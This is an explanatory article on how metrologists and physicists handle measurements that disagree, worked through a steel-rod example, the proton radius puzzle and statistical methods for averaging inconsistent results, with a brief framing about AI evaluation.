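# Discordant measurements in physics and metrology, and what they teach about AI evaluation

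## What does it mean for two measurements to disagree?

Metrology is the science of measurement, and much of its daily work is comparison. Two laboratories, or two quite different kinds of experiment, measure the same quantity, and each publishes a number with an estimate of how far off it may be. Usually the numbers agree to within those estimates. Occasionally they differ by far more, and then somebody has to find out why. Physicists have had to do this for the radius of the proton, the strength of gravity, the lifetime of the free neutron and the expansion rate of the universe. Thermometer makers had the same problem in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and metrologists would not redefine the kilogram until two very different methods agreed.

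AI testers face a related difficulty when two estimates of what one system can do lie far apart, because it is often unclear whether one of the tests is faulty or the tests measure different abilities. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complain that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. Metrologists have a well-developed vocabulary for specifying what is being measured, and it applies even to something as simple as a steel rod.

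### What a measurement result contains

The standard reference is the International Organization of Legal Metrology's (OIML's) *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), which eight international bodies approved jointly. It starts with the *measurand*, the quantity that someone intends to measure. A steel rod is slightly longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C. If the measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C, an uncorrected reading taken at 23 °C is a measurement of a different quantity.

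Suppose a machine shop sends a steel rod about 700 mm long to laboratory A and asks for its length at 20 °C. The laboratory measures the rod 25 times. The readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.010 mm, because hands shake a little and the floor vibrates. This is *statistical error* (the vocabulary's term is "random error"), which varies unpredictably from one reading to the next. Averaging reduces it. The mean of 25 readings has a standard deviation of 0.010/√25 = 0.002 mm, and the mean of 2,500 readings would have one of 0.0002 mm.

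A *systematic error* shifts every repetition the same way, so repeating the measurement does not reveal it. If the reference bar in laboratory A is a little shorter than its certificate states, every reading of the rod comes out too long, and taking 2,500 readings does not reduce the error. The laboratory has to look for such errors in other ways, such as sending the bar away for recalibration. When it knows of an effect, it applies a correction and includes the remaining doubt about that correction in its uncertainty. Suppose this remaining doubt is 0.0022 mm.

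The *standard uncertainty* of a result is the spread of values that the result leaves plausible, stated as one standard deviation. Laboratory A combines the two components of its uncertainty as √(0.002² + 0.0022²), or about 0.003 mm. It reports 700.010 mm with a standard uncertainty of 0.003 mm, which metrologists shorten to 700.010(3) mm, where the figure in brackets is the uncertainty in the last digit. The extra readings would have lowered the uncertainty only to 0.0022 mm.

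A stated uncertainty leaves out any effect that nobody thought of. OIML acknowledges that the interval of plausible values rests on the assumption that no one made a mistake in the measurement. That assumption sometimes fails even for very skilled experimenters. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Mohr, Newell and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that determined the ratio of Planck's constant to the mass of a rubidium atom. The 2011 result had a relative standard uncertainty of 1.2 parts in a billion. By the time the same group published a better version in 2020, it had found systematic effects in the earlier apparatus that it had not recognised before. The new value was lower by about 3 parts in a billion, two and a half times the uncertainty the group had originally stated. Nobody could correct the 2011 value afterwards, so the 2020 value replaced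 it.

Metrologists still argue about what the word "uncertainty" should mean. The current vocabulary defines it as a parameter, a number that characterises the dispersion of the values attributed to a measurand. The minutes of the *28th Meeting* (2026) of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the vocabulary, record a competing proposal to define it as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". Two-thirds of about 450 respondents at a webinar in July 2025 liked the proposal, though half also wanted more justification for it, and the drafters of the next edition have kept the old definition for now. The difference matters when results disagree, because a laboratory can correctly calculate a small parameter and still have good reason for doubt.

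One more term is necessary. Very few instruments display the measurand itself. If laboratory A works at a temperature T, it has to convert the length L that it observes into a length at 20 °C:

L₂₀ = L / (1 + α(T − 20 °C))

where α is the fraction by which the steel lengthens per degree. The formula is a small piece of physics, and the result is only as good as the physics. *Linking theory* is the name used here for the theory that turns what an experimenter observes into a value of the quantity, and that lets results from different routes be compared. The nearest term in the vocabulary is "measurement model", the equation that connects the measurand with everything else involved. For the rod, the linking theory fits on one line. For the proton it is a long calculation in quantum theory that turns the frequency of a laser into a radius, and one of the routes to the Hubble constant, the present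 expansion rate of the universe, needs a model of cosmic history from shortly after the big bang.

### The size of a gap

The machine shop now sends the same rod to laboratory B, which reports 700.035(4) mm. The two results differ by 0.025 mm, and whether that is a lot depends on the uncertainties. The usual measure is the *tension*, the gap divided by the combined standard uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

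Here x₁ and x₂ are the two values and u₁ and u₂ are their standard uncertainties. For the rod, the combined uncertainty is √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005 mm, so z = 0.025/0.005 = 5. Physicists call this a tension of 5 sigma. If laboratory B had reported 700.020(4) mm, the tension would have been 2 sigma.

If the stated uncertainties are right and errors follow a bell curve, a gap of 2 sigma or more turns up by chance about once in 22 comparisons. Such a gap is a reason to look again and not much more, since a laboratory that makes a few dozen comparisons a year should expect one or two. A gap of 5 sigma or more turns up by chance about once in 1.7 million comparisons, so the sensible conclusion is that the stated uncertainties are wrong or the errors don't follow a bell curve.

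These odds measure how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. They don't show which laboratory is more likely to be right, because the formula treats the two alike. They are also very sensitive to the uncertainties in the denominator. If both laboratories had quoted uncertainties twice as large, the same 0.025 mm difference would have been a tension of 2.5 sigma, and chance produces a tension at least that large about once in 80 comparisons. OIML therefore sets no universal threshold. It defines two results as compatible when they differ by less than "some chosen multiple" of the uncertainty of the difference, and the people comparing the results choose the multiple.

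The formula also assumes that the two laboratories' errors are unrelated. Suppose both had calibrated their equipment against the same master bar, and that 0.002 mm of each laboratory's uncertainty came from that bar. An error in the bar would shift both results equally and cancel in the difference. The uncertainty of the difference would then be about 0.004 mm, and the tension would rise from 5 to about 6 sigma. The shared bar is a bigger problem when the laboratories agree, because both may be wrong by the same amount. Metrologists therefore value *independent methods*, which share no input, apparatus or assumption that could make them err together.

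### Four explanations of a large gap

If chance will not explain the 0.025 mm, four possibilities are left.

One method may contain an error that no one has noticed. For example, the reference bar in laboratory B may have worn down at the ends, so everything measured with it comes out too long. Similarly, a bathroom scale on thick carpet can be wrong by about the same amount every morning.

Another possibility is that neither laboratory made a large error, but their stated uncertainties are too small. If both had understated them by a factor of 2.5, the correct tension for the rod would be 2 sigma, which needs little explanation. Two spectators who time a race with hand-held stopwatches and quote their results to a hundredth of a second will disagree at nearly every race, because their reaction times vary by more than that.

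The linking theory may be wrong. Laboratory B might read its instruments perfectly in a hot room and then correct to 20 °C with the expansion coefficient of the wrong alloy. Someone who counts the seconds between lightning and thunder and allows a kilometre for each second will place the storm about three times too far away, even with a perfect watch. Physicists hope for this explanation most, because a wrong linking theory can mean new physics. For the Hubble constant, *The Unsettled Number* (Cervantes-Cota, Galindo-Uribarri and Smoot, 2023) reports both the opinion that the discrepancy is a measurement error and the opinion that the standard model of cosmology lacks something. It calls for a critical revision of the methods before anyone invokes new physics.

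Two measurements can also disagree because the methods measure different quantities. Two route planners may give 80 km and 100 km between the same two towns because one measures along the roads and the other in a straight line. Steel lengthens by roughly 12 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so a 700 mm rod grows by about 0.025 mm between 20 °C and 23 °C. If laboratory B reported the length at its room temperature of 23 °C, that expansion accounts for the whole gap.

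The rod also shows that the explanations can overlap. Whether laboratory B made an error or correctly measured a different quantity depends on what the machine shop asked for. It asked for the length at 20 °C, so the missing correction was an error; if it had asked for the length at room temperature, laboratory B would have done nothing wrong. OIML's note on incompatible results gives only two explanations. Either the measurement was not correct, for instance because its uncertainty was too small, or the measured quantity changed between measurements. The note does not mention a wrong theory separately, though in physics people have often cared most about that possibility. The number 5 is the same under every explanation, so telling them apart takes further experiments.

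### When the definition is loose

Suppose the machine shop had asked only for "the length of the rod". Workshop temperatures may range from, say, 18 °C to 25 °C, which changes the rod's length by about 0.06 mm, twelve times the combined uncertainty of the two laboratories. No instrument could have given the shop a single answer. The uncertainty that comes from not fully specifying the measurand is called *definitional uncertainty*. OIML describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty that anyone can achieve for a given measurand. Reducing it requires a more complete definition of the measurand.

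A definition is never complete. Once the shop has specified the temperature, it could also specify how the rod is supported, since the rod sags a little under its own weight, and which points on the end faces the laboratory should measure between. Similarly, most people are about a centimetre taller in the morning than at night, so anyone who wants a person's height to the millimetre has to name the time of day.

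The International Vocabulary of Metrology makes an exception for fundamental constants and treats each as having a single true value. So when measurements of Newton's gravitational constant disagree, we can't easily blame a vague definition of the quantity. Early thermometer makers were at the other extreme, because they had no definition of temperature that did not refer to some thermometer.

### CODATA and the six cases

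The Task Group on Fundamental Constants, set up in 1969 by CODATA, the Committee on Data of the International Science Council, publishes recommended values of the fundamental constants every four years. It fits the constants together by least squares, looking for the set of values closest to all the data, with more precise data given more weight. It cannot average the measurements of each constant separately because some measurements depend on several constants. The frequencies of light that hydrogen absorbs, for instance, depend on both the Rydberg constant, which sets the scale of atomic energy levels, and the radius of the proton. According to a summary from the BIPM, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, the 2022 edition used 133 input data and 79 adjusted constants.

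A CODATA value is the best number available for practical use on the closing date (31 December 2022 for the latest edition), but it does not settle which measurements were right. When results disagree, the Task Group may leave data out or multiply the stated uncertainties by an *expansion factor* chosen to make the results statistically compatible. For Newton's constant, that factor was 3.9 in both the 2018 and 2022 editions.

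We can apply the tension formula to measurements of the proton radius. Measurements on ordinary hydrogen and its heavier form, deuterium, give 0.8529 femtometres (a femtometre is a millionth of a billionth of a metre). Measurements on muonic atoms, where a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, replaces the electron, give 0.84060(66). Mohr and colleagues put the tension at 2.8 sigma and add that the puzzle "is not yet over". They print the uncertainty of the larger value as 0.0013, which would make the tension more than 8 sigma, but this is presumably a misprint. They also give the relative uncertainty as 51 parts in 10,000, which is 0.0043 femtometres, and with that figure the formula gives 2.8.

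CODATA covers the proton radius, Newton's constant and the Planck constant, on which the kilogram now depends, but not the Hubble constant, the neutron lifetime or the thermometers. The gaps below are rounded.

| Quantity | Rival methods | Size of the gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proton radius | Light absorbed by ordinary hydrogen; light absorbed by muonic hydrogen | 0.853 against 0.841 femtometres; 2.8 sigma in data to the end of 2022 | Largely settled in favour of the smaller value |
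| Newton's gravitational constant | Torsion balances, pendulums and other devices that sense the pull of laboratory masses | About 5 parts in 10,000 between the extreme results | Open |
| Neutron lifetime | Counting decays in a beam; counting the survivors in a trap ("bottle") | About 9 seconds in 880; roughly 4 sigma | Open |
| Hubble constant | Distances and speeds of galaxies ("late" route); light left over from the big bang ("early" route) | About 73 against 67 km/s per megaparsec (3.26 million light years); roughly 5 sigma | Open |
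| Temperature on early thermometers | Mercury, alcohol and air as the expanding fluid | Several degrees between alcohol and mercury halfway up the scale | Settled in the nineteenth century |
| Planck constant, for the kilogram | Weighing a mass against an electromagnetic force (Kibble balance); counting the atoms in a silicon sphere | About 1 part in a million at its worst | Settled; the new definition took effect on 20 May 2019 |

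## How was the proton radius puzzle resolved?

In 2010 a team working in Switzerland measured the radius of the proton with muons instead of electrons. The result was about 4 percent smaller than the accepted value, and its uncertainty was less than a tenth as large. For more than a decade physicists disagreed about which value was right. Newer measurements on ordinary hydrogen also give the smaller radius, and most physicists who worked on the problem consider it solved. They still don't know what was wrong with the older measurements.

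### What the radius is

A proton has no sharp edge, so its radius needs a definition, and the definition comes from scattering. An electron that flies past a proton exchanges momentum with it, and physicists write the square of that momentum as Q². If all the proton's charge sat at one point, theory would predict very accurately how the electrons scatter. The charge actually occupies some space, which weakens the force in hard collisions. The *electric form factor*, G_E, is the factor by which it weakens. In the gentlest collisions the electron senses only the total charge and G_E equals 1. It then falls as Q² rises:

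G_E(Q²) ≈ 1 − r²Q²/6

The charge radius r is defined by the slope of the proton's electric form factor at Q² = 0. For a simple cloud of charge, it is the root-mean-square distance of the charge from the centre. Miller (2026), a theorist who worked on the problem from the start, points out in the review *The Proton Radius Puzzle* that magnetic, weak or gravitational probes would give different radii. The three methods discussed here all aim to measure the charge radius, and therefore the same slope.

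One method is to scatter electrons from hydrogen and measure the slope directly. The other two use atomic energy levels. In S levels, the electron has a small chance of being inside the proton, where the pull is weaker than that of a point charge. The proton's size therefore weakens the binding slightly, in proportion to r². In P levels, the electron almost never gets that close, so the effect is negligible. Spectroscopists can look for the shift in ordinary hydrogen or in muonic hydrogen, where a muon replaces the electron.

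### Why hydrogen needs two frequencies

In simplified form, the energy of the nth S level of hydrogen is

E(nS) ≈ −R/n² + L/n³

where R is the Rydberg constant, expressed as a frequency of about 3.29 billion MHz. L is the Lamb shift of the lowest level, a small correction that comes from quantum electrodynamics (QED), the quantum theory of light and charged particles, and from the size of the proton. Miller gives L ≈ 8172 + 1.56r² MHz, with r in femtometres. If r is 0.84, the proton's size contributes about 1.1 MHz.

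A laser measures only the difference between two levels. For the jump from 1S to 2S, the formula gives a frequency of

f₁ = (3/4)R − (7/8)L

which is one equation with two unknowns. A second jump, say from 2S to 8S, supplies another:

f₂ = (15/64)R − (63/512)L

Multiplying the second equation by 3.2 and subtracting the first removes R and leaves 3.2f₂ − f₁ ≈ 0.48L. The radius can then be calculated from L.

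Physicists at the Max Planck Institute of Quantum Optics in Garching, Germany, have measured f₁ to about 4 parts in 10¹⁵, or 10 Hz, so nearly all the uncertainty is in f₂. With f₁ fixed, changing the radius from 0.876 to 0.841 femtometres changes f₂ by only about 14 kHz, or 18 parts in a trillion. Bullis, Tavis and colleagues (2026) say in *Precision Spectroscopy of 2S-nS Transitions in Atomic Hydrogen* that the laser light used for the measurement typically shifts such lines by 100 to 400 kHz, which experimenters have to correct for.

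The 2S and 2P levels have the same n, so the Rydberg constant R cancels in the difference between them and a single measurement of that interval gives the radius. In ordinary hydrogen, however, the intervals predicted from the two candidate radii differ by only about 12 kHz.

### What the muon adds

The muon in muonic hydrogen is about 200 times heavier than an electron and orbits about 200 times closer to the proton. The proton's size shifts the atom's energy levels in proportion to the orbiting particle's probability density at the centre of the atom, which grows as the cube of the particle's mass. The shift is therefore about 200³, or 8 million, times larger in muonic hydrogen than in ordinary hydrogen, while the atom's other energies grow only in proportion to the mass. The proton's size accounts for about 2 percent of the 2S–2P interval in muonic hydrogen, against about one part in 7,000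 of the Lamb shift in ordinary hydrogen. A moderately precise measurement of muonic hydrogen can therefore give a more precise radius than an extremely precise measurement of ordinary hydrogen.

At the Paul Scherrer Institute, the CREMA collaboration stopped slow muons in thin hydrogen gas, where about 1 percent formed atoms in the 2S level that lasted about a microsecond. The team fired an infrared laser pulse at each atom. If the frequency was right, the atom jumped to the 2P level, fell at once to the 1S level and emitted an X-ray. The team counted the X-rays while changing the laser frequency. According to Miller, it first searched the frequencies that the accepted radius predicted, found no signal, and had to readjust the equipment to find it at another frequency.

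The muonic measurement gave a proton radius of 0.84184(67) femtometres. Hydrogen spectroscopy had given 0.8758(77), a difference of 4.4 sigma by the tension formula. In the 2010 CODATA edition, Mohr and colleagues combined the hydrogen data with electron scattering data and recommended 0.8775(51), 7 sigma from the muonic value. An improved muonic measurement in 2013 gave 0.84087(39).

### The explanations that physicists tried

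The puzzle prompted many papers, and Pohl, Gilman and colleagues reviewed the possible explanations in *Muonic hydrogen and the proton radius puzzle* (2013). *Proton Charge Radius and Precision Tests of QED* (2014) reported that further studies had already ruled out many of them and that none had won wide acceptance. Critics raised only a few concerns about CREMA's muonic experiment, and CREMA studied each one and ruled it out. The muonic line lay outside the range predicted from the electron results by much more than its own width, and the two muonic lines that CREMA measured agreed with each other.

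The theory linking frequency to radius could also have been at fault, since a missing term in the muonic calculation would have produced a wrong radius from a correct frequency. Theorists checked the QED calculation and found no missing term large enough to explain the discrepancy. Nuclear physicists proposed that the muon might distort the proton more than assumed, through an exchange of two photons. This effect would grow as the cube of the nuclear charge, making it eight times larger in helium than in hydrogen. Measurements on muonic helium ruled it out.

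Physicists were most excited by the proposal that a force acts differently on muons and electrons. In the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, the two differ only in mass. At the time, the muon's magnetism also seemed to disagree with theory, by almost 3 sigma, and several theorists tried to explain both puzzles with the same new particles. Nobody has found such particles, and theory and experiment now agree on the muon's magnetism. Miller adds that no theory of this kind that also holds at high energies could explain a difference in radius as large as 4 percent.

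### Fifteen values and one shared frequency

This left the older hydrogen measurements, which looked strong because there were many of them and they agreed. Their average, 0.8758(77), had a small uncertainty because it combined 15 results. *The Proton Radius Puzzle* (2015), an earlier review with the same title as Miller's, puts the individual uncertainties at more than 2 percent, which is more than half the gap.

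Miller objects that the 15 results were not independent. Three came directly from the 2S–2P interval, but the other 12 each paired a different second frequency with the same 1S–2S frequency, and the average treated them all as independent. He concludes that the average's uncertainty of 0.0077 was probably too small. The three 2S–2P results, which did not need the shared frequency, gave 0.868(22) on their own, only 1.2 sigma from the muonic value.

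For example, if each of the 15 results had an uncertainty of 0.030 and the errors were unrelated, the average would have an uncertainty of about 0.008. If half of each uncertainty, 0.015, came from a common source, averaging would not reduce that part, and the average's uncertainty would be about 0.016. This would reduce the tension with the muonic value from 4.5 sigma to about 2.

The 1S–2S frequency itself probably didn't cause the discrepancy, though. By the formulas above, it would have to be wrong by about 45 kHz to move the radius from 0.841 to 0.876, and its stated uncertainty was about 10 Hz. Sharing an input matters only to the extent that the input might be wrong. The older measurements also had less secure things in common. They used the same theory, and *Proton Charge Radius and Precision Tests of QED* notes that one group had produced most of them, so a single systematic error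 could have affected them all. Miller is probably right that the average was overconfident, but the shared laboratory is better evidence of that than the shared frequency.

### Mixed results, 2017 to 2022

Several groups set out to measure ordinary hydrogen precisely enough that a single experiment could distinguish the two radii. The table takes their results from Miller's list. The last column gives the tension between each result and the latest evaluation of the muonic value, 0.84060(39).

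| Year | Place | Transition | Radius (femtometres) | Tension with muonic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Garching | 2S–4P | 0.8335(95) | 0.7 sigma |
| 2018 | Paris | 1S–3S | 0.877(13) | 2.8 sigma |
| 2019 | Toronto | 2S–2P | 0.833(10) | 0.8 sigma |
| 2020 | Garching | 1S–3S | 0.8482(38) | 2.0 sigma |
| 2022 | Colorado | 2S–8D | 0.8584(51) | 3.5 sigma |
| 2026 | Garching | 2S–6P | 0.8406(15) | 0.0 sigma |
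| 2026 | Colorado | 2S–8S, 9S and 10S | 0.8433(31) | 0.9 sigma |

The first of the new measurements, of the 2S–4P transition in ordinary hydrogen, favoured the muonic value. Maisenbacher (2025), in *Precision Spectroscopy of the 2S-nP Transitions in Atomic Hydrogen*, the revised version of his 2020 doctoral thesis, describes its difficulty. The two radii predicted frequencies 8.9 kHz apart, but the observed line was about 20 MHz wide, so the team had to find its centre to about one ten-thousandth of its width. Interference between neighbouring lines also made the line slightly lopsided, which the team corrected using a detailed model of its shape. The 2019 measurement in Toronto was also valuable because it used the 2S–2P interval and did not depend on the Rydberg constant.

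The Paris measurement supported the larger radius. *New measurement of the 1S-3S transition frequency of hydrogen* (2018) reports an uncertainty of 2.6 kHz, while the frequencies calculated from the two radii differ by 7 kHz. The Paris group used a continuous laser on a beam of atoms at room temperature. In 2020 the Garching group measured the same transition with short laser pulses on atoms cooled to a few degrees above absolute zero. *The Proton Radius Puzzle and Discrepancies in Proton Structure Measurements* (2025) gives the Garching uncertainty as 0.72 kHz.

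The two 1S–3S experiments measured the same frequency in the same atom, so comparing them requires no theory, and new physics cannot explain a difference between them. The radii they give are 2.1 sigma apart, which chance produces about once in 30 comparisons. The disagreement is due either to chance or to an error in one of the experiments. Physics World's *Has the proton radius puzzle been solved at last?* (2020) quotes Simon Thomas of the Paris group, who thought the smaller radius more reliable but could not say what might have shifted his group's result. In the same article, Wim Ubachs, a spectroscopist in Amsterdam, declared the puzzle "finally resolved". This was premature, because the Colorado result of 2022 fell between the two radii, 3.5 sigma from the muonic one.

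### The 2026 measurements

Maisenbacher, Wirthl and colleagues (*Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen*, 2026) measured the 2S–6P transition in Garching. Its line is about three times narrower than the 2S–4P line. The two disputed proton radii predict 2S–6P frequencies about 12 kHz apart, and the group measured the frequency to 0.48 kHz. This required finding the centre of the line to 1/15,000 of its width.

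The main obstacle was the Doppler effect. The atoms left a nozzle at 4.8 degrees above absolute zero but still travelled at about 200 metres per second, the speed of an airliner. If they had met the laser beam head-on, the frequency would have been wrong in the sixth digit, and the group needed more than twelve. The experimenters took three precautions:

- They crossed the beam of atoms at right angles with two laser beams running in opposite directions along the same line. An atom drifting towards one beam drifts away from the other, so the two Doppler shifts are equal and opposite and cancel in the average. This works only if the returning beam retraces the first almost perfectly, and building the optics for it took several years.

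- They also checked that the cancellation had worked. A second laser put the atoms into the 2S level, and the group interrupted it 160 times a second. The atoms that arrived later after each interruption were the slower ones. The group sorted the signal into 16 *velocity groups*, with average speeds from 253 down to 65 metres per second. Any leftover Doppler shift would be proportional to speed, so the group plotted the frequency against speed and extended the line to zero. On average, the slope was zero within its uncertainty.

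- The opposing beams caused a new problem, the *light force shift*. Two such beams form a standing wave with bright bands 205 nanometres apart. At this temperature an atom behaves as a wave that extends over a comparable distance, and it diffracts from the bands much as light diffracts from a grating. This distorts the line. The group calculated a correction of 1.15 kHz, more than twice the final uncertainty, and tested the calculation by tilting the beam of atoms. The model predicted that the tilt would change the frequency by 4.21(61) kHz, and the measured change was 4.32(1.83) kHz.

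The analysts worked with a random offset added to the frequencies and removed it only after they had studied the main systematic effects, so they could not steer the result towards a preferred radius. A colleague then repeated the analysis independently. In one check, the group changed the polarisation of the light, and one of the two lines it studied moved by 4.08(1.77) kHz more than the group's model predicted (2.3 sigma). After examining the shape of the line, the group attributed the discrepancy to random error.

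The measured radius was 0.8406(15) femtometres, 5.5 sigma from the 2014 CODATA value. The result is convincing partly because the corrections, apart from two that theory gives almost exactly, add up to only 1.74 kHz. The two radii correspond to frequencies 12 kHz apart, so even if all of those corrections were wrong, they could not explain the difference.

The Colorado group published its result in *Physical Review Letters* a few weeks later. Bullis and colleagues measured three jumps, from 2S to 8S, 9S and 10S, in which the atom absorbs two photons at once. These lines are much narrower than 2S–6P, but intense laser light shifts them. The group added a second laser of a different colour, which shifted the lines in the opposite direction and reduced the net shift by more than a factor of ten. After 48 blinded measurements over seven months, it obtained a radius of 0.8433(31) fm. This value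 uses a recent improvement in QED theory. The older theory gives 0.8422 fm, which is lower by about a third of the uncertainty.

The two experiments are vulnerable to different errors. Dumé (2026), in *Physicists confirm proton radius is smaller than we thought*, quotes Maisenbacher on the advantage of one-photon transitions, which need smaller corrections, and Dylan Yost of the Colorado group on the advantage of narrow lines. Both experiments rely on the 1S–2S frequency and much of the same theory. The muonic and Toronto measurements don't need that frequency, though, so it is hard to see how a single mistake could have produced all four values.

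The hydrogen results since 2017 average 0.843(1) fm, with the 2S–6P measurement contributing most of the weight. Miller concludes from this that the puzzle is over. The average is still about 1.8 sigma above the muonic value, mostly because of the 2020 Garching and 2022 Colorado results, but that is an ordinary amount of disagreement.

### Why scattering has not settled it

Electron scattering is the most direct way to measure the slope that defines the proton radius, but its results have been the hardest to interpret. A 2010 experiment at Mainz gave a radius close to the old hydrogen value. In 2019 the PRad experiment at Jefferson Lab in the United States gave 0.831 femtometres, with a combined uncertainty of about 0.014. Miller puts the difference between the two results at three standard deviations.

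The slope is defined at Q² = 0, where nobody can measure. At a Q² of 0.1 (in inverse square femtometres), the two candidate radii change G_E by only about 0.1 percent, and few experiments can measure the number of scattered electrons that accurately. At a Q² of 1 the difference is 1 percent, but the curve has begun to bend. The next term in Miller's version of the series, r⁴Q⁴/120, is about 0.4 percent there, and its true size depends on how the charge is distributed inside the proton. Experimenters therefore fit a curve to their data and extend it to Q² = 0, and the slope depends on the kind of curve they choose.

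The same scattering data can give either the large or the small radius. A 2020 reanalysis of the Mainz data produced the small one. The Mainz and PRad form factors agree where Q² lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and diverge above that. Mohr and colleagues left scattering data out of the 2022 CODATA adjustment because analysts had not agreed on how to treat them. Miller thinks the omission was understandable but a little harsh, since the data at low Q² favour the small radius. PRad-II, an upgraded experiment, began taking data in March 2026 and aims for an uncertainty of 0.43 percent, about a tenth of the original gap. MUSE, which scatters muons and electrons from protons in the same apparatus, finished its main data-taking in December 2025.

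### Did anyone find the old errors?

The new measurements outweighed the old ones but mostly did not explain why the old ones differed. Maisenbacher anticipated this in his thesis, writing that the puzzle "might fade away" and that physicists may never find a common experimental factor that shifted the older hydrogen data. The Paris group had already written in *High-Resolution Hydrogen Spectroscopy and the Proton Radius Puzzle* (2019) that it could not exclude an unsuspected systematic effect in hydrogen spectroscopy. Colorado State University's announcement, which SciTechDaily republished as *A Decade-Long Physics Mystery May Finally Be Solved* (2026), attributes the earlier disagreement to subtle measurement problems or uncertain constants, without naming any.

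The most recent disagreement is between two of the Colorado group's own measurements. Its 2026 radius differs by about 2.5 sigma from the one it published in 2022, and Bullis and colleagues say they found neither a likely fault in the theory nor an underestimated systematic effect that would explain the difference. They do explain why the 2S–8D transition used in 2022 was riskier to measure. The laser could not separate the closely spaced components of its upper level, stray electric fields can distort the line, and magnetic fields shift it. These are reasons to trust the newer value more, but the group has not shown that any of them caused the difference.

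The Paris result of 2018 is in the same position. The Paris and Garching groups both planned to measure the 1S–3S transition again in deuterium, whose nucleus contains a neutron as well as a proton, and Thomas hoped this would help clarify the disagreement.

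## What can statistics do with results that do not agree?

The average proton radius from ordinary hydrogen still includes the unexplained high results from Paris in 2018 and Colorado in 2022. People who compile physical data regularly have to publish one value and one uncertainty when some of the results are probably wrong and it is not clear which. Statisticians have devised several ways of combining such results, and these can give noticeably different answers.

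Suppose the machine shop sends its steel rod to two more laboratories. In micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) above 700 mm, the four results are now:

- Laboratory A: 10 ± 3
- Laboratory B: 35 ± 4
- Laboratory C: 32 ± 6
- Laboratory D: 27 ± 12

### The weighted mean and chi-squared

The usual average gives precise results more weight. Each value xᵢ has a weight wᵢ equal to 1/uᵢ², where uᵢ is its standard uncertainty, and the *weighted mean* and its uncertainty are

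x̄ = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ, u(x̄) = 1/√(Σwᵢ)

For the rod, the weights are in the ratio 16 : 9 : 4 : 1. The mean is (16×10 + 9×35 + 4×32 + 1×27)/30 = 21.0 micrometres, with an uncertainty of 2.2. If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors are independent, no other weighting gives a smaller uncertainty.

The figure of 2.2 comes entirely from the stated uncertainties. *Practical Statistics* (2017), a guide for physicists, warns that the combined uncertainty does not depend on whether the measurements agree. If laboratory B had reported 350 instead of 35, the uncertainty of the mean would still be 2.2.

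To check the agreement, statisticians calculate *chi-squared*:

χ² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/uᵢ²

Each term is the square of a result's distance from the mean, in units of that result's uncertainty. If the uncertainties are right, χ² should be about N − 1, where N is the number of results. It is N − 1 rather than N because the mean was calculated from the same results and lies a little closer to them than the true value does. For the rod, χ² is 13.4 + 12.3 + 3.4 + 0.3 = 29.3, when it should be about 3. A value that large would occur by chance about once in half a million times.

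### Multiplying every uncertainty

The oldest remedy comes from Raymond Birge, the American physicist who, as Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, recounts, began the regular adjustment of the fundamental constants in 1929. Birge proposed multiplying all the uncertainties by the same number, now known as the *Birge ratio*:

R = √(χ²/(N − 1))

This makes χ² exactly N − 1. For the rod, R is √(29.3/3) = 3.1, so the uncertainty of the mean grows from 2.2 to 6.8. The mean stays at 21.0 because multiplying every uncertainty by the same number does not change the relative weights.

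The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), the standard compilation of particle properties, uses the same formula and calls the result a *scale factor*. The group reasons that at least one experiment has probably underestimated its uncertainty. Since nobody knows which, it assumes that all of them did so by the same factor. If two equally precise results lie far apart, the scaled uncertainty is about half the distance between them. The group applies the factor only when χ²/(N − 1) is moderately above 1. When the ratio is very large, it may guess a wider uncertainty or publish no average at all. The ratio for the rod is 9.8, so the group might well refuse to average these four results.

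CODATA's Task Group chooses its expansion factor differently. In its adjustments of Newton's constant, it has enlarged the uncertainties until every result lies within twice its enlarged uncertainty of the mean, which gave the factor of 3.9. The worst result for the rod, laboratory A's, is 3.7 times its uncertainty from the mean, so the factor would be 1.8 and the final uncertainty 4.0.

Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* that CODATA's rule is too strict for large sets. Even if 16 results all have correct uncertainties, there is a 53 percent chance that at least one lies more than two uncertainties from the mean, and the rule would then enlarge uncertainties that were already correct.

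A factor calculated from only four results is itself very uncertain. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) accounts for this with a Bayesian version of the Birge ratio, which multiplies the usual ratio by √((N − 1)/(N − 3)). With four results, this extra factor is 1.7, which raises the uncertainty of the rod's length to 11.9. With 20 results, it would be only 1.06.

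### Adding dark uncertainty

Multiplying every uncertainty by 3.1 treats the laboratories very unequally. Laboratory A's uncertainty grows by 6 micrometres and laboratory D's by 26, although nothing suggests that D did a worse job of estimating its errors. A *random-effects model* adds the same amount to everyone instead. The model for each result is

xᵢ = x + λᵢ + εᵢ

where x is the true length, εᵢ is an error of the size that the laboratory stated, and λᵢ is an additional offset peculiar to that laboratory. The offsets follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. Michael Thompson and Stephen Ellison called this extra component *dark uncertainty*, because it becomes visible only when someone compares independent results.

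The most common way to estimate τ, which medical researchers use to combine clinical trials, is the DerSimonian–Laird formula:

τ² = (χ² − (N − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

The numerator is the part of χ² that the stated uncertainties do not account for. For the rod, τ is 14.4 micrometres, which is larger than any of the four laboratories' stated uncertainties. The weights become 1/(uᵢ² + τ²), and because τ is so large, they are much more equal. Laboratory A's share falls from 53 to 29 percent, and laboratory D's rises from 3 to 18 percent. The mean moves to 25.6, with an uncertainty of 7.9. If τ were larger still, the result would approach an unweighted average, which metrologists have deliberately used to set a consensus value for the kilogram.

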